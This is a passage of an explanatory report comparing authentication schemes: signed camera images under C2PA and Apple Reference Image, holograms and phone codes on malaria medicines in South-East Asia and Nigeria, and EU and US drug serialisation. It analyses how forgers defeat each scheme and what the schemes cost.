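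Buchanan concludes that nobody can realistically repair C2PA on Android. That may well be true against a government or a well-funded company. Most people who share fakes would never go to the trouble of compromising a phone, but they might not have to, because one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of others.

Jang gives the general reason for such failures, which is that a signing program can confirm that it received certain pixels but not that they came from the sensor. In nearly all cameras and phones, the connection between the sensor and the processor has no protection against false data. Moving the signing program into a secure part of the processor therefore doesn't help if someone feeds it a false picture.

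### Signing inside the sensor

The obvious remedy is to have the camera's sensor sign each picture. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, proposed a chip that does this in March 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). Six months later Apple began selling the iPhone 18 Pro, which uses the idea under the name Apple Reference Image.

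*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how the feature works. Each sensor creates its own key in the factory and never releases the secret half. When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its firmware can't alter the picture. It then signs the unprocessed brightness values. The phone's security chip signs a few other details, such as the zoom.

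Raw data doesn't look like a photograph, and processing it would break the sensor's signature. Other systems therefore sign the finished picture, after the phone's software may have changed it. Apple instead lets the photographer send the signed raw data to its servers. The servers check the signatures, process the data just enough to make the picture viewable, and sign this reference image with Apple's key. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version, and anyone who compares it with the reference image will see what has changed.

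Apple also has a better method of dating pictures. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest one together with the picture. After the shot, the phone requests another. If the phone received one timestamp at 14:00 and the next at 14:10, the photographer must have taken the picture between those times. Nobody could have included the 14:00 timestamp in an older picture, because it didn't exist yet. If the phone has no connection for two days, the interval grows to about two days, which is still short enough to show that a picture of a flood wasn't taken last spring.

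Apple also runs an AI model that estimates whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of its sensors. If one sensor's pictures drift too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. This is narrower than Nikon's response, which affected every user, but broader than the Pixel's approach of using a separate key for each picture. Apple keeps the model's workings private so that forgers can't practise against it.

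### Photographing a screen

A forger can get past even a perfect sensor by photographing an AI image displayed on a good monitor. The signature will be valid and the time will be right, because the camera did record the light from the monitor at that moment.

Before Apple's launch, Buchanan predicted that the company's control of its own hardware might push forgers towards this method. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same possibility after the launch. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens, although specialist camera apps have long checked for them.

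A camera that also measures distance could catch many of these fakes. In a real station, the nearest pillar might be two metres away and the far wall 40, but on a monitor they are both at the same distance. The camera would have to sign the distances along with the picture, because a forger could otherwise replace them.

Measuring distance is not conclusive either. A poster or document is flat even when the photograph of it is genuine, and a short-range depth sensor can't distinguish a real skyline from a picture of one. The camera could also look for the fine grid of a screen, or for the way objects shift against each other as the photographer's hand moves. But these signs are only probabilistic, so a signing camera needs a detector to weigh them, and detectors raise false alarms.

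That may be acceptable for a newspaper that receives 500 signed pictures a day, since a 1% false-alarm rate would give it only about five extra to examine, but a large platform would have far too many.

Even an opportunist who could never extract a key or break into a phone can buy a monitor and a tripod and photograph the screen, although a convincing result takes some care with focus and reflections.

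### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

A detailed record helps a picture editor, but it can put a photographer in danger. Two pictures with the same camera serial number, like the one Bray found, came from the same camera, so a protester who once posted a holiday picture under their own name could be identified from a later picture of police violence. Printer dots created the same risk, but reading them required a microscope and knowledge of a secret code, whereas Content Credentials are meant for anyone to read. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that C2PA cameras and programs generate much of this data automatically, so photographers may not know what they are publishing.

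WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses, has worked on this problem for about 15 years. Gregory, who works there, recalls that it began building its own secure camera tools after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake. Its report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, which Gregory co-wrote, assessed such tools against fourteen dilemmas. WITNESS wants cameras to show that a picture is real without showing who took it, so it has reasons both to support signing and to worry about it.

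Apple's design meets much of that demand. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, and the system doesn't need the photographer's location or name. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's argument that photographers in conflict zones should not have to give up anonymity to prove a picture is authentic.

Schneier also writes that the system can verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone. Apple says it requires that no outside observer be able to do this. Probably only Apple's own system can link the pictures, which it would need to do to revoke all those from one sensor. InfoQ reports that developers objected to this dependence on Apple's cloud. A photographer has to trust Apple's technical safeguards, and also has to connect to its servers before anyone else can check the picture.

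Some of the people who most need proof can't use the feature. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, citing regulatory requirements, and iPhones in the EU could display reference images but not capture them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). If editors and courts come to expect a signature, they may doubt witnesses who could not provide one.

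### What signing costs

The more attacks manufacturers try to prevent, the more they have to spend. Adding credentials in software is comparatively cheap, but Apple needed a new sensor, a factory process to certify each sensor's key, and servers to process the pictures. A company that buys its sensors from a supplier would first have to persuade that supplier to change them.

The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, according to Apple's announcement, quoted in Tsai's *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026). A newspaper would spend about $60,000 to buy one for each of 50 photographers. For someone who wanted the phone anyway, the main extra burden is switching to Reference mode before something happens. In Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026), the image-forensics expert Hany Farid expects adoption to take time because people need new hardware and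 have to choose the mode.

Dedicated cameras have a similar problem. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) found that signing was concentrated in high-end models as of April 2026. Professionals often use these models, but a passer-by who sees a station flooding will probably have an ordinary phone.

News organisations also have ongoing work. They have to keep their own signing keys safe, add timestamps to archived pictures before certificates expire, and decide what to do when two checking tools disagree. A newspaper that had relied on Nikon's service in September 2025 would also have had to reassess every picture signed with it.

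### Passports and pictures compared

The cryptography in passports and pictures is similar, but the conditions around it are very different.

| | Passport | Signed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Place of signing | Secure government office | Usually a device in the owner's hands |
| Life of the signing key | Three months or less is recommended | From one picture (Pixel 10) to many (other cameras) |
| How to deceive the signer | False papers or a blended portrait | A photographed screen |
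| Effect of one revocation | All passports signed with that key | From one picture to all those signed with a shared certificate |
| Check for revocations | Border agencies receive regular lists | Optional under C2PA |
| Changes after signing | None | Cropping, compression and other edits |
| Copies | A copied chip is evidence of fraud | Copies are normal |
| Comparison with reality | The traveller's face | Other pictures and witnesses |

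One signature is enough for a passport because its data stay the same for ten years, but almost every photograph is changed before publication, and each change requires either another trustworthy signer or a separate original for comparison. C2PA uses additional signers, while Apple uses a separate original, called a reference image. Apple's approach requires trust in fewer programs, but the reference image also shows everything the photographer removed from the ordinary version, including the face of a bystander who needed protection.

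Publishers such as newspapers can work more like a passport office by examining a picture, then signing it on their own computers with their own certificates. C2PA allows this because a viewer can rely on the latest signer even when the picture's earlier history is incomplete. There are far fewer newspapers than cameras, and a newspaper that signs a fake risks its reputation. Because the newspaper keeps the signing device, a forger can't attack it at leisure and has to deceive the picture desk instead.

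A news desk still has to decide whether to believe a stranger who sends in a picture of a flooded station. A signed original from the stranger's phone would be useful evidence, especially if it had a reliable timestamp. But an editor may learn more from the pictures taken just before and after it, and from a call to the station, than from the signature.

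## Holograms and phone codes on malaria medicines

People buying malaria tablets often have only the pack to go by, whereas a picture editor who doubts a photograph can call a witness. Manufacturers and governments have therefore tried marks that an untrained buyer can check in the shop. The best-documented examples are holograms in South-East Asia and scratch-off codes in Nigeria.

### Fake artesunate

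Artesunate is a malaria drug developed in China. Counterfeits began spreading through mainland South-East Asia around 1998, and they copied a single brand, made by the Chinese company Guilin Pharmaceutical. Guilin's blister packs carried a hologram, a foil label whose picture changes colour and seems to move when tilted.

In *A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade*, Newton, Fernández and colleagues (2008) analysed 391 packs of artesunate collected between 1999 and 2006 in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar and on the Thai–Myanmar border. Half of the packs (195) were counterfeit. The counterfeit tablets contained at most 12 mg of the drug instead of about 50 mg, and many contained none. All 195 packs carried Guilin's name, and 61% of the packs sold under that name were fake. These shares are rough because the collectors sampled at random only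 in Laos. Elsewhere they took packs that were convenient to collect or that local organisations asked them to test.

By early 2007 the team had found 16 types of imitation. The oldest had no label, and some later ones had crude stickers. The best copied the words "Guilin Pharma" in microscopic print and a registration code visible only under ultraviolet light. One type had a ring that seemed to move only when the pack was tilted up and down, whereas the movement on the genuine hologram appears when the pack is tilted from side to side.

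### Pollen, rock and two arrests

To find out where the fakes came from, the researchers looked at what else was in the tablets. Many contained calcite, a mineral used as filler. In all but one of the samples tested, the calcite's carbon and oxygen isotopes suggested it had formed at high temperature, like the calcite mined in southern China near the Vietnamese border. Under a microscope, a specialist also found pollen from walnut relatives, pines, alders and other plants typical of southern China and the mountains along its border.

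Pollen can travel far on the wind, and the pollen in the samples may have come from an ingredient rather than the factory. But the packaging and chemistry also fitted a source in southern China, with one trade route running west into Myanmar and another east into Vietnam and Cambodia.

In March 2006 the head of Interpol presented the evidence to China's Ministry of Public Security. Police then arrested two people, one of whom had allegedly bought 240,000 fake blister packs from the other. Police seized 24,000 packs, but the rest had allegedly been sold at the Myanmar border. Guilin exported 272,000 genuine packs to Myanmar and Thailand in roughly the same period, so fakes made up about 47% of this trade. The suspects were still awaiting trial when the study appeared, and the arrests may not have affected the eastern route.

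The pollen was there by accident, like the traces that AI detectors look for. The forgers had no reason to remove it, because as far as the team knew, nobody had used pollen to trace fake medicines before. But the method was slow and expensive, and only one laboratory in the region could do it.

### Why the hologram didn't protect buyers

Experts were good at spotting fakes from the packaging. The researchers had genuine packs for comparison, a magnifying lens, an ultraviolet lamp and a list of Guilin's real batch numbers. Laboratory tests confirmed that every pack they had judged to be fake was fake.

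A buyer had none of this, and the regional figures suggest that a rough imitation was enough.

| | Eastern group (Vietnam, Cambodia, southern Laos) | Western group (Myanmar, Thai border, northern Laos) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Guilin-labelled packs that were fake | 79% | 41% |
| Fakes with an imitation hologram instead of a plain sticker | 11% | 73% |
| Fakes with an invalid batch number | 1.5% | 73% |

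Fakes were about twice as common in the east, where most of them had only a sticker. Buyers there also had little chance to learn what a genuine hologram looked like. If the packs in shops resembled the sample, someone comparing two random Guilin packs had a 63% chance of holding two fakes. A Canadian cashier, by contrast, handles thousands of genuine notes for every counterfeit.

Checking the printed numbers would not have helped much in the east either, because the forgers had copied valid batch numbers. The bar code also scanned normally on all seven fakes the team tried.

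The forgers seem to have put their effort into whatever people would notice. Some fakes contained chloroquine, an older malaria drug that no longer works against the deadliest form of the disease in Asia. Newton and colleagues suspect the forgers added it for its bitter taste, which people in the region expect from malaria medicine. Other fakes contained a little real artesunate, which may have been meant to fool a quick dye test. The seized packs lacked an ultraviolet code that hardly any buyer could have seen, although an earlier imitation, probably from the same source, had carried it.

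Someone who accepts a fake banknote usually finds out when a shop or bank refuses it, but a malaria patient swallows the tablets, so they can't be tested afterwards. If the fever continues, the family will probably blame the malaria, and if the patient recovers anyway, they may credit the tablets. Nearly half of the 51 fakes the team examined by mass spectrometry contained paracetamol, which lowers a fever without curing malaria, so the medicine could seem to work at first. In Quercioli and Smith's model, people check more carefully when they have more to lose. A malaria patient has far more to lose than a cashier, but checking carefully doesn't help someone who can't tell real packs from fake ones and never learns which were fake.

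### A code to send by text message

With a phone code, the buyer doesn't have to judge the label, because a database checks the code. Ghana's mPedigree and the American company Sproxil were early providers. Nigeria's medicines regulator, NAFDAC, introduced its Mobile Authentication Service in 2010 and extended it to all malaria medicines and antibiotics in January 2012.

NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Procurement and the Management of the Mobile Authentication Service* (2018) set out how the service should work. The buyer scratches a panel on the pack to reveal a code, then texts it free of charge to the number printed beside it. If the code is in the provider's database, the reply confirms that the product is genuine and gives its name, registration number, batch and expiry date. If not, the reply says that the product is not verifiable and asks the buyer to call a helpline.

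Forgers can't easily make up a valid code. Twelve digits allow a trillion combinations, so even if 100 million codes were in use, a random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching one. Forgers can copy a code from a genuine pack, but each code is supposed to work only once. If a forger printed the same code on 1,000 packs and 50 buyers checked, the first would be told the medicine was genuine and the other 49 would get a warning.

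That depends on the database recording which codes people have used. Gabel, Lächele and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria*, using medicines bought in 2021 and 2022. They sent 16 codes a second time. Eight replies correctly said that the code had been used, four said again that the product was genuine, and four messages got no answer within five minutes.

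The first replies were not very informative either. Of 45 codes tested, 42 produced a message that the product was genuine, but half of those messages gave no other information. The replies for three different tablets identified them as "Triclav Syrup".

### How forgers got around the codes

The simplest response for counterfeiters was to leave the code off. Gabel and colleagues found nine medicines among their 260 samples that were falsified or probably falsified, and none of them had a code. A missing code would have exposed the fakes if all genuine packs had carried one, but only 29% of the medicines that should have had a code did. Eight of the nine fakes were types of medicine that the rule required to carry a code. About 6% of all packs of those types were fake, compared with 9% of those without a code, so a missing code gave buyers little reason to refuse a medicine.

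The four clearest fakes named manufacturers that apparently don't exist. Forgers who invent a company don't have to imitate anyone's security label. Forgers can also switch to a brand without codes. Roger Bate, who has written a book on black-market medicines, predicted this in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighting Fake Medicines With Codes and Cellphones*.

A bolder forger could print a working code panel with his own phone number and answer every message with "authentic". AlpVision, which sells a rival technology, mentions reports of this but doesn't identify any cases. The weakness exists even if it has never been exploited, because buyers get the number to text from the pack they are checking. Nigeria had five approved providers, each with its own number, so the public had no single number to remember.

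Printed registration numbers are even easier to fake. The four clearest fakes all had one, but three of the numbers weren't in NAFDAC's public database and the fourth belonged to another product. The database also lacked more than half of the numbers across all the packs, so a missing number was weak evidence that a pack was fake. Ogunsakin (2026) was still warning Nigerian readers about these numbers in October of that year, in *A NAFDAC number doesn’t automatically mean a drug is genuine*.

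### Few checks and a fragile business

There is no good national figure for the share of buyers who used the codes. Sproxil handled its first million checks in two years and reached ten million less than two years later, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Crowdsourcing the fight against fake drugs* (2014). Those counts don't give a rate without the number of coded packs sold. Uzochukwu and Chinedu-Okeke (*Audience Awareness and Use of Mobile Authentication Service*, 2017) surveyed 191 people in two towns in Delta State and found that awareness and use were both fairly low. The reasons included poor phone networks and the many packs without codes.

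Providers' business model may have been part of the problem. Buyers could check codes for free, and manufacturers paid for the service in the hope of winning back sales from counterfeiters (World Economic Forum, *Fighting the scourge of fake medicines*, 2014). Providers don't seem to publish their price per pack, but one told Oyetunde, Ogidan and colleagues (*Mobile authentication service in Nigeria*, 2019) that the service was profitable only if buyers checked fewer than 5% of codes.

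If 5% is the break-even point, a provider has to sell labels for 20 packs to cover one exchange of messages. If half of all buyers checked, the messages would cost ten times what the provider could afford. Yet NAFDAC's guidelines made providers pay for publicity, so they had to encourage checks they could not afford to answer. PLAC, a Nigerian policy group, reports that a member of the House of Representatives later complained that publicity had declined and that most over-the-counter medicines no longer had codes.

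The system's failures also hurt honest sellers. Some manufacturers shipped packs before anyone had activated the codes, and phone and power cuts delayed replies. Pharmacists complained that customers then suspected them of selling fakes. Oyetunde and colleagues surveyed 326 pharmacists, and only 53% were keen to use the service.

Nobody has shown that the codes reduced counterfeiting. Providers pointed to higher sales of coded medicines, but one admitted that no study had tested the effect on fakes. Estimates of the share of bad medicines in Nigeria fell from 67% in 2001 to 5% in 2012, but the estimates are doubtful, and the codes can't be the main cause of the fall because they became compulsory only in January 2012. Kenya has required similar codes on seed packets since 2018, but J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that more than 40% of packets observed in shops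 still had some kind of problem.

### Genuine medicine of poor quality

At least a tenth of medicines in low- and middle-income countries are substandard or falsified, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024). It estimates spending on these products at about $30.5 billion a year. A falsified medicine misrepresents what it is or who made it, while a substandard one may come from the company on the label but fail to meet quality standards.

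The figure apparently comes from a 2017 WHO study that combined surveys of about 48,000 samples from 88 countries and found a failure rate of 10.5%. Infection Control Today reported that WHO called this "just an indication" at the time. Center for Biosimilars gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that reflects only the number of samples and doesn't account for surveys that were unrepresentative, unpublished or written in another language. The cost estimate seems to be little more than the failure rate multiplied by a market size of $300 billion.

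The combined figure also doesn't show how many bad medicines a phone code could catch. Of the 260 Nigerian samples, 66 failed the quality tests, but at most nine of those were falsified. A correctly working code would have confirmed most of the others as genuine. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* (2017), a study of malaria medicines in eight countries, warns that this confirmation may give buyers false assurance. A valid digital signature can similarly give viewers false assurance about a misleading photograph.

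### Badges on pictures

An "authentic" badge in the corner of a picture would be even easier to forge than Guilin's hologram, since anyone can copy it from a screenshot and paste it onto another image. A forger may not even need to copy a real badge. Gabel and colleagues found two packs with a logo that read "WHO GMP CERTIFIED QALITY [sic] PRODUCT", although WHO doesn't issue such certificates. The capsules contained the right amount of the drug. People who have never looked closely at the official badge for photographs would probably accept an invented one too, especially if it had a tick.

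Several African countries put a green leaf logo on subsidised malaria medicines that met quality standards, and people came to recognise it where there were mass-media campaigns. The best evidence that they knew the logo was that more people used the medicines, but the subsidy could also explain that increase. Recognising the logo is also much easier than telling a genuine one from a copy.

An "AI-generated" badge has the opposite problem, because a forger will crop it out. If only some AI pictures carry the badge, its absence means about as little as a missing code on a Nigerian medicine. The badge could also do harm if people get used to seeing it and start to assume that pictures without it are real.

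Either badge would be better placed outside the picture, in a part of the screen that only the viewer's app controls. The app can check the signature or watermark and show the result there. This avoids the weakness of the Nigerian phone numbers, because the person who posted the picture doesn't choose where the check is sent. A link or QR code inside the picture would bring the weakness back, since it could lead to a website that approves every picture.

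People would still have to learn that a badge inside the picture means nothing. The Bank of Canada taught cashiers to tilt a note instead of just looking for a shiny stripe, and an app could teach people to tap the badge and see whether a record opens. But while a cashier finds out about a mistake when the bank rejects the note, someone fooled by a false badge may never find out, so years of looking at badges may not make them better at spotting fakes.

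## Serial numbers on every medicine pack

Nigerian buyers could choose whether to check the code on a pack of malaria tablets. Since 9 February 2019, EU law has instead required a unique code on nearly every pack of prescription medicine, and pharmacists must scan it before giving the pack to a patient. Anyone with a printer can copy the code, so the protection comes from a database that records which codes pharmacies have already used.

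### From the factory to the pharmacy counter

The manufacturer prints each box with a square barcode that contains a product code, a serial number, the batch number and the expiry date. It also seals the box so that people can see whether it has been opened. Before the batch goes on sale, the manufacturer uploads the codes to a European hub, which passes them to the national databases of the countries where the boxes will be sold. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit body set up by the drug industry, wholesalers and pharmacies, runs the hub.

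Tschorn's *securPharm and FMD verification* (2026), a guide to the German part of the system, describes what happens at the counter. The pharmacist scans the barcode, and the software looks for the same code in the database. If the code is there, matches the batch and expiry date, and is still active, the software switches it off, which is called decommissioning, and the patient gets the box. If the code is unknown, already switched off or inconsistent with the other data, the system raises an alert, and the pharmacist should keep the box until somebody has found out why.

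Nobody records a pack's journey between the factory and the pharmacy. Wholesalers have to check only the riskier packs, such as returns and those bought from a wholesaler that has no contract with the manufacturer. Traders who buy medicines in one European country to resell in another have to switch off the old codes and upload new ones, according to *Medicine Shortages*, a proposal for using the same data to monitor supplies.

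The system also avoids much of the privacy problem of printer dots. In Germany, one company holds the manufacturers' data and another handles the pharmacies' queries, which it passes on anonymously, so neither can work out which pharmacy sold which box.

### One code on a thousand packs

A forger who invents serial numbers for 1,000 fake packs will probably not get even one past pharmacies that scan every pack, because EU rules require the chance of guessing a valid number to be less than 1 in 10,000.

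Buying one genuine pack and copying its code onto all the fakes is hardly better, because each code is meant to work only once, as with Nigeria's phone codes. At most one fake gets through, and the genuine pack triggers an alert if it is sold later.

Copying 1,000 different codes once each, from unsold packs, works much better. Each code is then on one fake and one genuine pack, and whichever reaches a pharmacy first passes. If each is equally likely to be first, 500 fakes reach patients and 500 pharmacists get an alert about a genuine medicine. A forger could do better still by choosing packs that will never reach a European pharmacy, such as packs smuggled abroad. But copying the codes requires access to 1,000 unsold packs, so mostly people with a contact in the trade could do it.

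Codes from used packs are easier to get, since anyone can take empty boxes out of a hospital's rubbish. But they are useless to a counterfeiter if the first pharmacy recorded the pack as dispensed, because scanning a copy then triggers an alert.

The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that pharmacies and hospitals failed to switch off 26% of the packs they dispensed in September 2023. By December 2025 the figure had fallen to 10%, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*. The table shows how many of the 1,000 fakes would get through at each rate, assuming that pharmacists skip packs at random and refuse any pack that triggers an alert.

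| Codes on the fakes | Every pack scanned | 10% skipped | 26% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0 | 100 | 260 |
| One genuine code, copied 1,000 times | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| 1,000 codes from packs already sold | 0 | 190 | 452 |
| 1,000 codes from packs not yet sold | 500 | 595 | 726 |

A fake with a code copied from a sold pack may go undetected if either the fake or the original wasn't scanned. The table is too pessimistic about invented codes, because some packs that aren't properly scanned still have their codes checked. Mac Namee explains in *FMD in Ireland* that Irish pharmacists sometimes scan a pack in the wrong mode, which doesn't switch the code off but would still expose an invented one. The table is too optimistic about forgers who know which pharmacies or hospitals don't scan, since they can sell to those places.

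### Eleven million alerts a year

Nearly all alerts are false. In July 2019, five months after the launch, RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reported that 40% of manufacturers hadn't connected to the system, and packs with missing or wrong data caused many of the alerts. False alerts also occur when a scanner is set up wrongly, someone has left caps lock on, or one pharmacy lends a pack to another after switching off its code.

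The system has improved. The share of scans that raised an alert was 0.18% in February 2022, according to the software company TraceLink's *European Union Regulatory Updates*. It fell to 0.17% in the spring of 2023 and 0.08% in December 2025. National rates vary widely. Finland had about one alert per 10,000 scans in 2025, according to its operator, Fimvo (2026), while Liechtenstein had more than one per 100 in early 2024.

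Confirmed fakes are too rare to show a clear trend. The EU's medicines regulator knew of 11 confirmed cases between 2019 and mid-2024, but only among medicines that it authorises for the whole EU. For other medicines, each country sets its own definition of a suspected or confirmed case, and nobody adds up the results. German pharmacists reported 16 suspected cases of tampering or falsification in 2021, 11 in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, according to *Faktenblatt Arzneimittelkontrollen Apotheken*, a fact sheet from their federation, ABDA. One case usually means a sample from one batch, so the number of packs involved is unknown.

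Pharmacies and others make about 14 billion scans a year, so December's alert rate would produce roughly 11.2 million alerts in 2025. Sources disagree on how many of those alerts would be for real fakes.

Before the launch, the Commission estimated that about 0.005% of packs in the legal supply chain were fake. Rotaru quotes this figure for EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation, in *European Medicines Verification System*. Mjaanes (2025), in *European Medicines Verification Organisation*, puts the number of packs at 10 billion a year. That would mean 500,000 fakes a year, and if each triggered an alert, about 1 alert in 22 would be correct.

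The estimate that 0.005% of packs are fake is almost certainly far too high for today. German pharmacies dispensed about 1.4 billion packs of all kinds in 2024, so that rate would mean 70,000 fakes, or 7,000 for each of the ten suspected cases that year. If only 1,000 fakes a year turn up in the whole system, about 1 alert in 11,000 is correct.

The 11.2 million alerts come to about three every two weeks for each of the more than 145,000 connected pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers. A pharmacist could work for a whole career without getting an alert for a pack that turned out to be fake. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they had stopped switching off codes because the alerts held up their work and annoyed patients. In March 2024 six countries still let pharmacists dispense a pack that had triggered an alert, provided they looked at it carefully first.

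Even a false-alarm rate below 1 in 500, lower than that of most AI detectors, made people stop trusting the alerts, because there were hardly any fakes to find.

The most effective remedy was fixing the causes of false alerts one at a time. Ireland ended its trial period in May 2022 and required pharmacies to investigate every alert. A year later its alert rate had settled at 0.05%, and in April 2023, 60% of its pharmacies had no alerts. In Germany, a manufacturer that uses the shared alert system has seven days to show that its own mistake caused an alert. Otherwise, the alert becomes a suspected falsification and must be reported.

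### What Europe gets for its money

By one industry estimate, manufacturers spent about €1 billion to set up the system, including the equipment that prints a different code on every box. The British generics association gave the estimate to The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Generics manufacturers have spent €700m on FMD implementation, says BGMA*).

The running costs are less certain because the published figures are mostly forecasts. BioPharm International's *EFPIA Advances Medicines Verification Project* quoted €120 million to €205 million a year. A later article in The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, put the cost to manufacturers at about €100 million. Rotaru's figure of 3 cents per pack would total €300 million for 10 billion packs. None of these figures seems to include the time pharmacists spend on scans and alerts.

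Even at €100 million a year, running the system had cost nearly €50 million for each of the 11 confirmed cases by mid-2024. This measure is unfair to the system because it leaves out medicines authorised by individual countries and any fakes the system deterred. But the benefit may still be small, since every national regulator that answered the consultants' survey thought its supply chain had been safe before the codes were introduced.

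Pharmaceutical Executive's *The Challenge of Taking on Falsified Medicines in Europe* (2023) reports a sharper objection from pharmacists, who argue that most fakes are sold on the internet, where the codes can do nothing to stop them. A person who orders slimming injections from an illegal website has no pharmacist to scan the box. RTÉ's *Over 750,000 illegal medicines seized by HPRA last year* reports that Irish officials detained 1,582 units presented as GLP-1 drugs (the class that includes Ozempic) in 2024 and 48,752 in 2025. These figures show that the fakes are online, but demand for the drugs soared over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that the codes pushed forgers there.

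The Commission credits the codes with making it harder to bring illegal products into the legal trade. That is plausible, though the Commission couldn't measure the effect.

### The American system of shared records

The United States chose a different design. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in November 2013, also requires a serial number on each pack. Every company that sells a medicine has to give the buyer a record of the sale and keep its own records for six years. There is no central database of active codes, and pharmacists don't have to scan each pack before dispensing it.

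If a pharmacy in Ohio becomes suspicious of a bottle it bought from a wholesaler, it can ask the manufacturer whether it ever made a bottle with that serial number, and the manufacturer has 24 hours to reply. Investigators can also trace the bottle back to the factory by asking each company in turn whom it bought the bottle from. This gives them the history that the European system leaves out, but these checks do little to stop a fake that nobody suspects.

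The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, has repeatedly postponed its deadlines. It moved the date for serial numbers on packs from November 2017 to November 2018. The last stage, electronic records for individual packs, was due in November 2023. The FDA first allowed another year, then gave manufacturers that were still connecting their systems until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025, and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Small pharmacies got until 27 November 2026, 13 years after the law was enacted.

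The FDA feared causing shortages, with some reason. In the American design, a missing electronic record can hold up a whole delivery, because the buyer isn't supposed to accept the goods without it. In Europe, a missing upload stops boxes one at a time at the counter. Europe had delays too, with Greece joining in 2025 and Italy in 2026, six and seven years after the launch.

### Refilled bottles with forged papers

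In August 2021 the American company Gilead warned that fake and tampered bottles of its HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy were circulating in the US. In court papers unsealed in January 2022, the company alleged that distributors it hadn't authorised had sold pharmacies 85,247 such bottles, worth more than $250 million, over two years.

According to Gilead, many were its own bottles, refilled and resealed. Some contained quetiapine, a drug for schizophrenia, which left one patient temporarily unable to speak or walk. The bottles came with the sales records that the law required, but these were forged to show that the bottles had come from Gilead through an authorised distributor.

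Complaints about the wrong tablets exposed the fraud. Gilead then compared the records with real sales and found that the listed transactions had not taken place. A pharmacy could have found this out earlier by calling the distributor named at the start of the chain. But the document looked complete, and it came from the seller, who had the most to gain from a false one.

Electronic records make this kind of forgery harder if the buyer checks them with the companies they name. But they may not help detect a refilled bottle, which can have a genuine serial number. American pharmacies don't deactivate serial numbers, so the manufacturer could truthfully confirm that it had made a bottle with that number. Under the European rules, the first pharmacy would have deactivated the number when it sold the original tablets, and the second pharmacy would have got an alert.

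A thief who changed the contents before the first sale would beat both systems if the new seal looked convincing. The Commission's consultants describe a colon-cancer drug that thieves stole from hospitals, tampered with and sold back into the legal trade under false credentials. The seal is the only part of the European system that protects against such tampering, and EU law doesn't specify how to design or check one.

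### Fake Ozempic with codes from real packs

Ozempic is a diabetes drug in an injection pen, made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk. Many people also want it for weight loss, and by 2023 the manufacturer couldn't meet the demand. That October the EU's medicines regulator reported that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received fake pens in German-language packs.

The fake packs had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic. Scanning them revealed that they were fake because the serial numbers were inactive. The regulator had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had sold one to a patient.

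This is the European system's best public success, but it was lucky, because the forgers had used codes that were already switched off. If they had copied codes from unsold packs, the first scan could have passed, and the pharmacist would have had to spot the fake by eye, which wouldn't have been easy. PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic 1 mg*, a German trade site's notice about fakes from two batches, warned that the outer boxes were indistinguishable from real ones. Only the pens were different, so pharmacists were asked to check them too.

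In December 2023 the FDA announced that it had seized thousands of fake Ozempic packs from the legal American supply chain. It told pharmacies to look for packs with lot number NAR0074 and serial number 430834149057. The World Health Organization later explained that this combination didn't match the manufacturer's records. The forgers had apparently used the crudest approach in the table above, printing the same invalid pair on many packs, and a compulsory lookup would have caught the first pack.

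American pharmacies had to rely on a public warning instead, and by then some of the fakes might already have been sold. In April 2025 the FDA seized several hundred more after Novo Nordisk reported them. This time the FDA gave pharmacies a lot number and the first eight digits of the serial numbers to look for.

A warning that lists a lot number can also mislead. Fakes found in Brazil and the UK in 2023 had the genuine lot number MP5E511, so a patient who looked it up would have learned only that Novo Nordisk had made a batch with that number.

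### Why a picture can't be used up

The European lookup is strong because several conditions hold at once. Nearly every genuine prescription pack has a code, so a pack without one is suspicious. The law requires a trained person to check the code against a database the seller doesn't control. The first sale deactivates the code, so a second pack with the same code is evidence of fraud, even if the copy is perfect.

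Some of this could work for photographs. A law could make platforms look up every uploaded picture in a register, and software could do this automatically. But registering nearly all pictures is as unrealistic as signing nearly all of them, except when a newspaper does it for its own pictures.

An ordinary photograph also can't have a one-time code. One box of tablets goes to one patient, but a news picture of the flooded station might legitimately appear on a million screens, so repeated lookups wouldn't be suspicious. The pharmacist with a doubtful Ozempic pack can at least open it and compare the pen with a real one, but copies of a digital file are identical, so comparing them reveals nothing.

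One-time use makes sense only where people are supposed to use a picture once. A car insurer, for example, could register the photographs that come with each claim and raise an alert when the same dent appears in a second claim. It would have to match the pictures by fingerprint, so some of its alerts would be about two different cars with similar dents. It would also miss a newly AI-generated dent, because no earlier claim would have included it.

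## Labels on platforms, and what happens when marks disagree

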